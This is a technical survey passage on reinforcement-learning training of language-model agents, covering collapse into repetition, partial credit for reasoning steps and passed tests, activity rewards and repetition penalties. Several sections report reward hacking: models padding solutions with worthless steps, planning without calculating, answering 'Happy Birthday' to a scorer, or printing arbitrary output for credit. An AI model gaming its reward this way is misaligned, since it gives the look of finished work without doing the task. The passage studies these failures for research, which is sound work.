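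Once the advantages had vanished, training could improve its objective only by reducing the KL penalty. The divergence, which had risen sharply during the collapse, fell and hovered around 0.05 for the rest of the run, but the reward stayed flat. One possible reason is that training code usually averages the divergence over the tokens in the output. After a long string of digits, the starting model also gives another digit a high probability, so the policy can keep writing digits and still diverge little from it on most tokens.

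### RAGEN and the Echo Trap

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how language-model agents collapse on four tasks. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on three small games and a 3-billion-parameter model on an online shopping task. Each batch had 16 rollouts from each of 8 starting positions, and training ran for up to 200 rounds of rollouts and updates.

| Task | What the agent does | Reward |
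|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Chooses between two named options | 0.15 for the safe option; 1 with probability 0.25 for the risky one |
| Sokoban | Pushes a box onto a target without trapping it | +1 for a box on target, −1 for a box off target, +10 for finishing, −0.1 per action |
| Frozen Lake | Crosses slippery ice where only a third of moves go as intended | 1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 |
| WebShop | Searches a shop and buys a product that fits a request | Depends on a successful purchase |

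In all three small games, success earns more reward than repetition. Bandit's risky option averages 0.25, compared with 0.15 for the safe one. Sokoban deducts 0.1 for every action, so an agent loses reward by pacing back and forth. Frozen Lake gives no partial credit.

In Bandit, a group can favour the worse choice. If a group has fifteen safe choices and one risky one, the risky choice gets an advantage of −3.87 when it loses, which happens three times out of four, and +3.87 when it wins. Its average advantage is therefore −1.94, even though its expected reward is higher. If the group has fifteen risky choices and one safe one, the safe choice gets an average advantage of about −0.15. The more common choice in a group therefore tends to stay more common, and the starting policy may determine which choice that is.

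Wang and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method that usually takes its baseline from a second network, the *critic*, which learns to predict future reward. In Bandit and Sokoban both methods improved at first and then collapsed, but PPO collapsed later and reached higher performance. PPO compares rewards with the critic's predictions instead of the group average, so it can still learn from a group of identical rewards while those predictions are wrong. Once the critic predicts 0.7, a reward of 0.7 gives no advantage under PPO either. On Frozen Lake GRPO was more stable, probably because random slips make future reward hard for a critic to predict. Both methods did well on WebShop, where the model started with a fairly high reward and its rollouts continued to vary.

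In the *Echo Trap*, the paper's name for this collapse, the agent reinforces reasoning that has earned reward locally until it produces little else. Early in Bandit training, the model gave varied reasons for choosing between options called Dragon and Phoenix. By step 150, its answers were nearly identical sentences saying it would pick Dragon, with no reason given. Dragon was the risky option with the higher average reward, so the model was repeating text, not a safe action. Successful training should cause some loss of variety, because a model that has found the right option needs less reasoning. Over 200 steps, the average length of the model's reasoning fell from 66 to 18 tokens in Bandit, but it also fell from 307 to 90 in Sokoban, where the agent was still failing most puzzles.

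The researchers looked for warning signs of the collapse by tracking the standard deviation of rewards within each group, the randomness of the model's output and the *gradient norm*, which measures the size of the change the algorithm computes to the model.

| Task | Standard deviation of rewards (PPO) | Average reward (PPO) | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Spikes at step 170 |
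| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Spikes at step 110 |
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Spikes at step 90 |

The standard deviation of rewards fell about 50 steps before the collapse on Frozen Lake but gave no warning in Sokoban. A fall is also ambiguous, because rewards become equal when every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, and Frozen Lake performance was near its best when the deviation dropped. Sudden or erratic changes in randomness often accompanied the collapse, and recovery was unlikely once the gradient norm had spiked.

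The main remedy was to rank starting positions by how much their rewards varied and train only on the most varied. In PPO runs on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the rollouts extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited only modestly. The researchers eventually kept 25% by default, though they warn that this may be too severe for other tasks. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) also supports filtering. It found that groups with little variation in reward give almost no task gradient, while the KL and randomness terms stay just as strong. But filtering can only select from the variety that remains, so if the policy repeats STERN in every game, there is no better group to keep.

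Two further changes delayed collapse and raised peak success. *RAGEN* dropped the KL penalty, which left the policy freer to move away from the starting model. It also raised PPO's limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability, from 20% to 28%, while keeping the limit on decreases at 20%. This lets the policy learn faster from a rare success. Mukherjee, by contrast, lists a stronger KL penalty among the possible fixes for the summary run. Each may be right for its own case, since a KL penalty can stop a model from drifting into strings of digits but can also keep an agent close to a starting model that plays badly.

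Training from more varied starting positions also helped. With the batch size fixed, agents trained on four rollouts from each position solved 25.4% of Sokoban puzzles drawn with unfamiliar symbols, while agents trained on 32 rollouts from each of fewer positions solved 20.2%.

These remedies kept training stable, but the agents still didn't find the better policy. Agents trained with the stabilised method solved 20.3% of Sokoban puzzles. A model trained with supervised learning on 1,000 solutions from a search program solved 74.6%, which suggests that a language model can learn to play far better than the reinforcement-learning agents did. On Frozen Lake, where the ice limits even a good player, the gap was small, with 21.8% for the stabilised method and 23% for supervised training.

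### Habits from before training

A language model may repeat itself even before reinforcement learning begins. Pretraining teaches it to continue text, and text that has repeated a phrase several times often repeats it again. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Google's Gemma2 models on a game in which the player presses buttons that give different random rewards. The researchers gave each model histories of past presses, varied how often the last button recurred, and recorded which button the model pressed next. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

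The larger models had another habit, closer to repeating a safe action. They settled early on the best button they had seen and stopped trying others. With ten buttons and 50 presses, the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65% of the buttons on average, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40%. They tried few new buttons after the first ten presses. With twenty buttons, the largest models tried 45%. None of these models had yet trained on the game, so group averages and partial credit cannot have caused this behaviour.

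Reinforcement learning then made these models explore more, although they still fell short of a good strategy. The feedback loop described above is therefore not inevitable. Whether it encourages or discourages exploration depends on how the agent's new actions compare with its old ones. In a game where a new button is often better than the current favourite, trying new buttons can earn an above-average reward. Trying new words is less rewarding for the Wordle agent because they usually lose.

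*Decoding*, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text, can make a policy look more repetitive than it is. Engineers often divide the model's scores by a *temperature* below 1, which favours likely tokens. If one token decides between repeating and a single alternative, a policy that repeats 90% of the time at temperature 1 repeats 98.8% of the time at 0.5. Wang, Wang and colleagues evaluated their agents at 0.5. If the policy always took the most likely token, it would repeat every time. A low temperature during training can do more lasting damage, because new actions drop out of the groups the policy learns from.

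### Updates that spill over between similar situations

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* that useless repeated actions occur more often in failed rollouts than in successful ones. They therefore dispute a common explanation for why agents rewarded only for success repeat themselves, which is that the algorithm reinforces every action in a successful rollout, including any useless repeats.

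Suppose an agent fails with probability p when it avoids a certain mistake and p + r when it makes it. If it makes the mistake with probability q, its overall success rate is 1 − p − qr, while its success rate after a mistake is 1 − p − r. The difference is −r(1 − q). Multiplying by how often the mistake occurs gives its expected advantage, before division by the standard deviation:

qr(q − 1)

This is negative whenever the mistake does some harm and the agent doesn't always make it. The earlier expression for Wordle has the same form, but its sign was positive because repeating STERN earned 0.31 more than the average new word. The lemma therefore shows that a reward for success alone should discourage harmful repeats. This result doesn't extend to partial credit, which can give a repeat a positive advantage.

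Yet Liu and colleagues found that repeats persisted under GRPO. They tested saved versions of their agent in situations where it had repeated an action. The share of situations where it repeated an action in at least five of ten trials rose during training, even though repeats were more common in failed rollouts than in successful ones.

They attribute this to *gradient coupling*, in which an update for one situation changes behaviour in similar ones. An agent doing household tasks in a text simulation sees nearly the same prompt at each step and has few possible actions. Opening a drawer may be right at one step and useless three steps later, but an update that makes it more likely at the first step can also make it more likely at the later one. To test this, the researchers made a single update on one prompt-action pair and measured the change in others. The effect was strongest when the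 action was the same and only the prompt differed. This shows that coupling exists, but not that it is strong enough to overcome the negative advantage over a whole training run.

Liu and colleagues model coupling as a constant push c toward the flawed action, which the agent takes with probability q. The correction against it, rq(1 − q), is strongest at q = 0.5 and weakens above that, in what they call the danger zone. With r = 0.2, the correction peaks at 0.05. If c is 0.03, an agent settles at about 18% repetition whether it starts with few repeats or at 70%. If it starts above about 82%, the push exceeds the correction and repetition keeps growing. If c exceeds 0.05, repetition grows from any starting level. The outcome can therefore depend heavily on the starting policy, as it did in the experiments. On unfamiliar types of household task, GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded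 48.4% of the time without prior training on examples and 85.1% with it.

To remedy this, the researchers also trained the agent to judge whether actions were good or bad, so that its internal representations of good and bad actions would move apart. They summarised its criticisms as advice and added the advice to the prompt. On unfamiliar household tasks, the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 69.7% to 81.5%. The average across familiar and unfamiliar tasks rose less, from 80.8% to 86.5%. Training took about 30% longer.

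The gains fit the coupling account but don't establish it. The method labelled an action bad if the agent later saw the same observation again, which directly teaches it to recognise loops. A larger model, DeepSeek V3, also helped pick the good examples. Either the labels or the larger model's help might have improved the agent without any change in coupling. Liu and colleagues measured a wider separation between the effects of good and bad actions, which is better evidence for their explanation than the success rates.

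### How to tell the explanations apart

These causes can combine. A pretrained habit may supply the first repeats, partial credit may place them above the group average, and coupling may carry them into situations where they earn nothing. Still, the three explanations lead to different expectations in some experiments:

| Observation | Partial-credit loop | Pretrained habit | Gradient coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
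| Repetition before reinforcement learning | May be low | Already high | May be low |
| Average advantage of repeats while they become more common | Positive | No fixed sign | Negative |
| Training from the start with a reward for success alone | Fewer repeats | Little immediate change | Repeats can continue |
| Training the same kind of agent without pretraining | Repeats can continue | Habit disappears | Repeats can continue |

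The advantage assigned to repeated actions is probably the most useful measurement, because training code already computes it. A researcher would need to record it while repetition is still increasing, because it falls to zero once all attempts in a group earn the same reward, whatever caused the repetition. Switching to a sparse reward after the policy is stuck would reveal little for the same reason, since all attempts in a group without a win would still earn the same reward.

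The evidence so far points to more than one cause. Some of the small-grid agents in the previous section got stuck under shaped rewards, even though they had no language pretraining, and none got stuck under the sparse reward. This is weak evidence that shaping has an effect. But agents can also get stuck without partial credit, since the Frozen Lake agents collapsed without it and the household agents repeated themselves under a reward for success. A more direct test would train one language model on one task, with and without partial credit, from the same starting point, and record the advantage of every repeated action.

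## What happens when language models are paid for partly correct work?

Researchers have given language models partial credit for reasoning steps, for passing software tests, and for visible signs of work such as editing a file. For the first two, several teams trained the same model with and without partial credit, much as the previous section proposed, but they mainly compared accuracy rather than the advantage of repeated actions. Partial credit often sped up early training but seldom led to a much better model. The simplest form, which adds up the scores for reasoning steps, made models worse than they were before training.

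### Credit for each reasoning step

A *process reward* scores each intermediate step of a solution, usually with a second network called a process reward model. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added one to the training of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it with PPO and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Leaving aside a KL penalty, a solution with K steps earned

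R = 5C + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K

where C is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and r is the score of each step, which is at most 1.

To train the scoring network, Gao and colleagues had another model continue each partial solution eight times. They labelled the latest step correct if any of the eight continuations reached the right answer. A needless step, such as restating the question or announcing a plan, should pass this test easily because it doesn't stop the other model from reaching the right answer.

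The model learned to write needless steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, then wrote single-word steps that scored 0.12 or 0.13. The return was 146.42, so the solution must have had well over a hundred steps. Even the worthless steps raised the total, because the formula had no penalty for them. Without discounting, about forty steps at 0.13 add as much to the return as a correct answer.

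Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and keeps only negative results:

min(r − η, 0)

A good step then gets no reward and a poor one gets a negative reward, so extra steps cannot raise the total. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the score of the next one. When these rewards are added up, every score except the first cancels, however many steps follow. The last step gets no process reward, because the reward for a correct answer already covers it.

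The table shows accuracy on MATH, first when the trained model always takes the most likely token and then when it samples at temperature 1. Every trained model also received the reward for a correct answer.

| Process reward added | Most likely token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| None | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Plain sum, after one pass through the data | 11.16% | 14.68% |
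| Normalised scores, after two passes | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Normalised scores, after five passes | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The model trained on normalised scores looked healthy after two passes but had collapsed by the fifth, so a short experiment could miss the problem. Clip and Delta prevented the collapse but added little to what the reward for correct answers achieved alone. Using both gave a lead of 0.86 points over that reward, which could be chance. A repeat of the comparison on six models gives stronger evidence. The combination beat the reward for correct answers on every measure except one model's accuracy when it always picked the most likely token.

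Gao and colleagues also tested the rewards without training a model, by taking correct solutions and adding nonsense steps at the end or repeating a step from the middle. The plain process reward gave the padded solutions far higher returns than the originals, while Clip and Delta kept the returns bounded. Padded solutions still earned higher returns when a fixed amount was deducted for every step, just as small step penalties fail to stop looping in games.

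### Adding the steps up or taking the weakest

A solution with one false step is usually wrong, even if its other steps are good. Engineers already account for this when they use process reward models to choose among several finished solutions, commonly judging each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, point out that training differs when it adds up the step scores, and they propose using the minimum there too.

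Suppose a problem asks for the price of three pens at £4 each, with £2 off the total. A correct solution multiplies 3 by 4 (score 0.9), subtracts 2 from 12 (0.8) and gives the answer as 10 (0.9). A wrong solution has the same first two steps but gives the answer as 12, which scores 0.1. The model can pad either one by stating twice more that three pens cost £12, for 0.9 each time. These scores are invented for illustration, and Clip's threshold is 0.8:

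| Solution | Sum | Minimum | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Correct, padded | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 1.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, padded | 3.6 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.9 |

The padded wrong solution scores higher than the plain correct one when the step rewards are summed. Adding a reward of 5 for the right answer would put the correct solution ahead again, but only until the wrong solution contained seven restatements. Padding can't raise the minimum, because another step can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Delta gives all four solutions the same total, so only the reward for a correct answer distinguishes the right solutions from the wrong ones.

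In their code, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum with a weighted average of the step scores. Each step's weight is proportional to exp(−r/T), where r is its score and T = 0.1, so low scores count much more than high ones. With this approximation, padding can slightly raise the reward. The correct solution above receives 0.84 without padding and 0.86 with it, but padding can't raise its reward above 0.9, the score of its best step. The wrong solution receives about 0.10 with or without padding.

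The researchers trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a set of reasoning steps that people had marked right or wrong, and used it to train three models on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on the sum of the step rewards, training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, compared with 39.5% before training.

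The scoring network gave high marks to steps that planned a solution and lower marks to the calculations that followed, some of which were wrong, so the model learned to plan and never calculate. Although the model wasn't repeating one sentence, this is close to repeating a safe action, because a plan is hard to get wrong and avoids the low score that a calculation risks.

Training with the minimum was stable for more than 200 steps and produced these averages on the five benchmarks:

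| Starting model | Before training | Correct answers only | Weakest step only | Weakest step, plus answers for a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Judging solutions by their weakest step did about as well as rewarding correct answers, and it reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps. The mixture in the last column did better, but its 5-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes mostly from AMC23, a contest with only 40 problems, and shrinks to 0.6 points without it. On the other two models, the mixture stays more than 3 points ahead without that contest. All the scores come from the best version of the model that Cheng and colleagues saved during each run, so they do not reflect any later collapse.

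When the weakest solution step was the only source of reward, the model later collapsed, and at around training step 270 it began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scoring network reads from left to right, so its high scores for these openings could not reflect the missing solution that should have followed. The minimum rule doesn't prevent this, because each extra step is another chance to lower the score, which favors the shortest answers. Clip has the same bias, because an empty solution has no steps to lose credit on. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

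A model can be rewarded for repetition even when its final answer is checked. In another run, with process rewards doubled, the model began to write long, highly repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried treating such solutions as wrong, but the model began repeating itself in ways their detector missed. Penalties for looping text have the same problem.

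### Credit for each test passed

Programming tasks have a natural form of partial credit. If a program passes k of a problem's K tests, its *pass-rate reward* is k/K. The strict alternative gives 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The pass rate looks safer than a process reward because each test counts once, so a program cannot earn more by padding.

A program can earn partial credit without solving the problem. If the answers are all yes or no, for example, a program that always prints "no" may pass half the tests. The developers of DeepCoder, an open coding model, used the strict reward because of concerns like this. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, they wanted to stop the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling simple edge cases without solving the core problem. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*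 also gives reward hacking as the reason for avoiding partial rewards.

Luo, Tan and colleagues report that DeepCoder, which has 14 billion parameters, solved 60.6% of problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming-contest benchmark, compared with 53.0% for the model it started from. A model that already succeeds that often has less need of partial credit. The developers also removed problems in advance if the official solution failed the problem's own tests, and Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview* adds that they filtered some problems by difficulty. DeepCoder therefore shows that a strict reward can work well for a capable model with well-chosen problems, but it is not evidence that partial credit would have done worse.

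Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, made the direct comparison. They trained three models on 3,521 problems, with 16 programs per problem in each group, and changed only the reward. Most runs used GRPO. One pair used RLOO, a similar method that subtracts the average reward of the other programs in the group but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the chance that a single program passes every test and the chance that at least one of 16 does, on 403 problems held back from training:

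| Model and method | One program, strict reward | One program, pass rate | Sixteen programs, strict reward | Sixteen programs, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

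With one program per problem, the strict and partial-credit rewards lead to nearly equal scores, except on Qwen3-4B, where the strict reward does better. With sixteen, the strict reward does better in all four comparisons by about 2 points, though each gap is only seven to nine problems. Partial credit also didn't lead models to solve a different set of problems. In the first pair of runs, the two models agreed on 97% of the training problems, and both failed on 774.

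Rewarding the pass rate helped early in training with GRPO, but helped less with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in reward when full solutions are rare.

Among groups whose rewards were not all equal, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, so a lack of signal does not explain why the early lead disappeared. Li and colleagues argue that these differences often push training in the wrong direction, because the pass rate is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right.

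Suppose four programs attempt a problem with ten tests. Two use a slow brute-force method, pass the six tests with small inputs and run out of time on the rest. A third handles only a special case and passes two tests. The fourth uses the right method but prints its answer in the wrong format, so it passes none. The rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which give group-relative advantages of 0.96, 0.96, −0.58 and −1.35. The algorithm penalizes the fourth program most, although it is the only one that a one-line correction would fix. The ranking might be sensible in another group, and misleading updates like this one partly cancel over many groups.

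Two variations did no better. One used the pass-rate reward for the first third of training and the strict reward afterwards. It ended at 40.6% with one program and 57.8% with sixteen, almost the same as the strict reward alone. The other gave harder tests more weight, an idea Li and colleagues took from Xiaomi's MiMo model, and ended at 40.4% and 55.3%.

### Giving the hard tests more weight

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that a plain pass-rate reward could do worse than a strict one, but that a more elaborate kind of test credit worked better. They attribute the plain reward's weakness to the number of easy tests. On TACO, a set of programming problems, they measured how often programs by Qwen3-8B passed each test before training. For 53% of the problems, over 90% of the tests were ones the model already passed over 80% of the time.

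Partial credit causes trouble when a problem has many tests that most programs pass but some fail. Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one. Program A passes the nine easy tests and gets a reward of 0.9. Program B passes the hard test and five easy ones and gets 0.6, so the algorithm favours A, even though B passed the test that the model usually fails. A test that every program passes does no harm, because it adds the same amount to every reward and so cancels out of the advantages.

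Wang and colleagues first divide each test's weight by roughly the number of tests of similar difficulty. The nine easy tests now share a total weight of 1, the same as the hard test has by itself. Program A earns 1, B earns 1.56, and the order reverses. They then multiply each weight by exp(−αρ), where ρ is the share of the model's current programs that pass the test and α sets how strongly to favour hard tests. The weights therefore change as the model improves. Finally, they calculate a separate advantage from a reward for passing every test and add the two together:

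A = A(all tests) + β × A(weighted tests)

where β sets how much the partial credit counts. This method beat the strict reward and learned reward models across several benchmarks, with a largest gain of 8.83 percentage points in the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

That gain is a best case, not an average, but it is hard to dismiss, and it conflicts with Li and colleagues' result, in which weighting hard tests brought no gain. Differences between the two methods might explain the conflict. Li and colleagues used the results of several models to sort tests into three fixed levels of difficulty, while Wang and colleagues recalculated difficulty from the model in training and kept a separate reward for complete success. The models and training problems also differed. Adding Wang and colleagues' two features to Li and colleagues' set-up one at a time would show which of them helps.

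### Credit for signs of activity

Some rewards go further and give credit for behaviour that usually accompanies success. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward of this kind for programs that often crash or print nothing:

| What the program does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Contains a syntax error | 0 |
| Is valid Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4k/T |

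Rewarding the early stages gives a weak model something to learn from, but it leaves little of the reward for solving the problem. A program that prints one arbitrary word earns 0.6, and a perfect program earns only 0.4 more. Suppose a serious attempt passes every test with probability p and otherwise crashes, which earns 0.2. Its average reward is p + 0.2(1 − p), which exceeds 0.6 only if p is above one half. A model that succeeds less than half the time therefore earns more by printing a word.

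Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that received activity credit on a much harder task, SWE-bench, in which a model must repair real bugs in software projects. The model trained on roughly 280 bugs in a sealed environment, where it could run commands and edit files over about ten turns.

Verma's first run rewarded only repairs that passed the tests. Within about 30 steps, a measure of randomness in the model's output fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its answers shrank to about four tokens. Verma suggests that the model settled on short outputs because they at least made nothing worse. But a short output and a failed repair both earned 0, so the reward did not favor one over the other. The collapse seems more likely to have started with rare lucky successes, which were the only source of differences in reward within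 a group. The run also had no KL penalty to counteract the collapse.

The next two runs added a KL penalty and another method for preserving randomness, which kept the model from collapsing but did not improve its reward. In the fourth run, Verma gave credit for signs of work: the length of the output, running commands, producing output, and producing a *diff*, which is a record of changes to the code. The model now had its first stable reward signal, because the rewards in a group were no longer all zero. Verma also changed how the algorithm averaged its updates over tokens, so the improvement may not be due to the credit alone.

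The fifth run also collapsed after about 20 steps. The sixth, with a lower learning rate and stronger safeguards, stayed stable until Verma stopped it at step 146, but the model gained no new ability to fix bugs. Only about 5% of its rollouts passed any test, so at most about 5% repaired the whole bug.

Verma argues that the credit rewarded activity instead of repair, and that the model responded with more edits, test runs and diffs. The average reward in the sixth run fits the first claim better than the second. It was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end. If the model had been earning more credit for activity, the average should have risen, unless something else in the reward fell at the same time. Counts of edits and commands over the run would be stronger evidence.

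Better partial credit might not have made the run succeed either. Verma also blames the small number of bugs in the training set, a reward that did not distinguish which of the ten turns had mattered, and a model that could rarely fix such bugs to begin with. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce, and points for running commands could keep training going without producing any successful repairs.

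### Earning credit twice, and getting closer to success

Two properties of partial credit explain much of this record: whether a rollout can earn it again without making progress, and whether earning it makes complete success more likely.

| Credit | Can a rollout earn it again without progress? | Does earning it make success more likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step scores | Yes, with each extra step | Only if the solution needs the step |
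| Clip, Delta or the exact minimum | No | Only if the solution needs the step |
| Share of tests passed | No, within one program | Sometimes |
| Extra weight for hard tests | No, within one program | Probably more often |
| Signs of activity | Yes, if every command or edit counts | Mostly at the start of training |

Partial credit does the most damage when a rollout can earn it repeatedly, which was the main fault in summing step scores. When Gao et al. and Cheng et al. removed the repeatable credit, the same scoring networks that had ruined the model became roughly harmless or somewhat useful, so their scores did contain some information about good reasoning.

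Whether partial credit brings success closer is harder to judge, and the answer can change during training. Every successful bug repair includes a file edit, so credit for editing helps while some rollouts edit files and others do nothing. Once every rollout makes an edit, a one-time reward for editing no longer affects the advantages. A reward that grows with the number of edits still separates the rollouts, but by how many edits they make. In Wordle, credit for a green letter stays useful for longer, because the letter rules out most of the possible answers for an agent that uses the clue.

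A model can also earn credit for the same test more than once if it may submit several programs in a row. Wang and colleagues' formulas for this case score each submission separately against the average of all submissions in the group, without comparing a program with the one before it. If a program passes more of the heavily weighted tests than average, submitting it again unchanged earns the same positive advantage from the partial credit, just as repeating STERN did in Wordle. The reward for passing every test shrinks with each extra submission, which discourages delay, but only in rollouts that eventually succeed.

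Giving partial credit only once per rollout stops a model from earning it endlessly within a rollout, but the model can still earn it in every new one. For example, it could print a single word each time and receive a reward of 0.6.

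## Does a repetition penalty restore the learning signal?

A *repetition penalty* lowers the reward when an agent repeats an earlier action, answer or stretch of text. If partial credit has given every rollout in a group the same reward, the penalty can make their rewards differ, so the algorithm again has differences to learn from. But those differences reflect how often each rollout repeated itself rather than how close it came to success, so an agent can learn to stop repeating itself and still fail the task.

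### The main forms

The simplest form charges for each repeated action. If a rollout earns R and m of its actions repeat earlier ones, its reward becomes

R − λm

where λ is the charge per repeat. An agent that guesses STERN six times in a game of Wordle repeats itself five times and loses 5λ.

In Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, the model gets several attempts at a mathematics problem, and the penalty compares its answers across those attempts:

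λ(1 − E/T)

Here T is the number of attempts and E is the number of different answers. The penalty is 0.8λ for five identical answers and zero for five different ones. It is proportional to the share of attempts that repeat an earlier answer, so the penalty for a single repeat is λ/2 over two attempts but only λ/10 over ten.

A model can also repeat itself within one piece of text. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a small model to write social-media posts. Their code looks for repeated phrases of three or four words and deducts 0.15 to 0.2 if the share of repetition passes 30%. One way to measure that share is

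1 − (number of different sequences)/(number of all sequences)

A six-word phrase written twice contains ten three-word sequences, of which six are different, so its share of repetition is 40%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Not Past*, are a different team, and they penalise errors that recur over the course of training. Their method, MEDS, stores the model's wrong solutions to each problem and sorts similar ones into clusters. A new wrong solution that falls in a cluster of n loses

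min(α log(n + 1), β)

With α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and a natural logarithm, the penalty is 0.11 for an error in a cluster of two and reaches its cap at a cluster of seven. The model attempts each problem 16 times in every pass through the data, so a common error can reach the cap in a single pass. After that, common and very common errors receive the same penalty.

Text-generation software often has a setting that is also called a repetition penalty. It changes how the program picks tokens but doesn't change the reward. The program usually divides the score of any token already in the text by a number such as 1.2, or multiplies the score if it is negative. If a repeated token scores 3 and the only other token scores 2, dividing by 1.2 lowers the chance of repeating from 73% to 62%. The setting doesn't change the policy, so turning it off brings the repetition back.

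Using a repetition penalty during training can put new words back into the groups. But the text is then sampled from different probabilities than the policy's own, and the update has to account for that. The penalty also discourages every token that has already appeared, including the format tags that a Wordle agent has to write on each turn.

### What a penalty does to a tied group

Suppose four lost Wordle games all end on STERN and earn 0.7 in letter credit. Every advantage is zero. The agent repeated a word four times in two of the games, three times in another and twice in the last. A charge of 0.1 per repeat gives these results:

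| Repeats | Reward before | Reward after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.90 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.51 |

The algorithm can learn from this group again. But if the agent had repeated itself four times in every game, all four rewards would have dropped to 0.3 and every advantage would still be zero. Penalties based on comparing rollouts with one another have the same problem. Krishnan and Evans also penalised posts that were too similar to others in the same group of eight, but eight identical posts all receive the same penalty. MEDS has the same limit when every rollout in a group makes the same error. A penalty therefore has to take effect while the policy still produces varied rollouts.

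The size of the charge doesn't matter in the table. If every game earns the same reward before the penalty, the advantage of game i is

Aᵢ = (mean(m) − mᵢ)/std(m)

and λ has cancelled out. A charge of 0.01 or 10 per repeat would give the same four advantages.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, give a general account of when an added reward helps. If O is the reward for the outcome and Φ is an added term with weight β, the variance of the total within a group is

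Var(O + βΦ) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When every rollout in a group fails, Var(O) and the covariance are zero, so the algorithm can learn only if the rollouts differ in Φ. Li and Shi argue that penalties on bad actions reliably produce such differences early in training, because some rollouts usually contain the bad action and others don't. Credit for progress is less reliable on hard tasks, where all the rollouts may fail to make progress.

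The restored signal favours the game with two repeats, regardless of which new words the agent tried in it. The penalty can help the agent win only indirectly, by getting it to try more new words. If new words win one time in twenty, about 4% of groups of eight contain a win when the policy repeats 90% of the time, compared with 34% when it never repeats.

### Choosing the size of the charge

The penalty does matter once the rewards differ for other reasons. In the earlier group of four sixth guesses, two repeats of STERN earned 0.7 each, and two losing new words earned 0.4 and 0.3. A penalty of 0.1 gives the repeats advantages of 0.96 and the new words −0.58 and −1.35, so training still favours repetition. A penalty of 0.4 lowers both repeats' rewards to 0.3, and the better new word gets an advantage of 1.73. New words averaged 0.39 in that example, so the penalty has to exceed 0.31 before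 repeating is worse on average.

A penalty that large can also make a loss earn more than a win. An agent that repeats itself four times and then wins on the sixth guess earns 1.17 − 4λ, while an agent that never repeats but loses with STORE earns 0.8. If λ is above about 0.09, the loss earns more, and at 0.4 the win's reward is negative. The designer can raise the reward for winning or penalise repeats only in lost games. MEDS does the latter, storing and penalising only wrong solutions.

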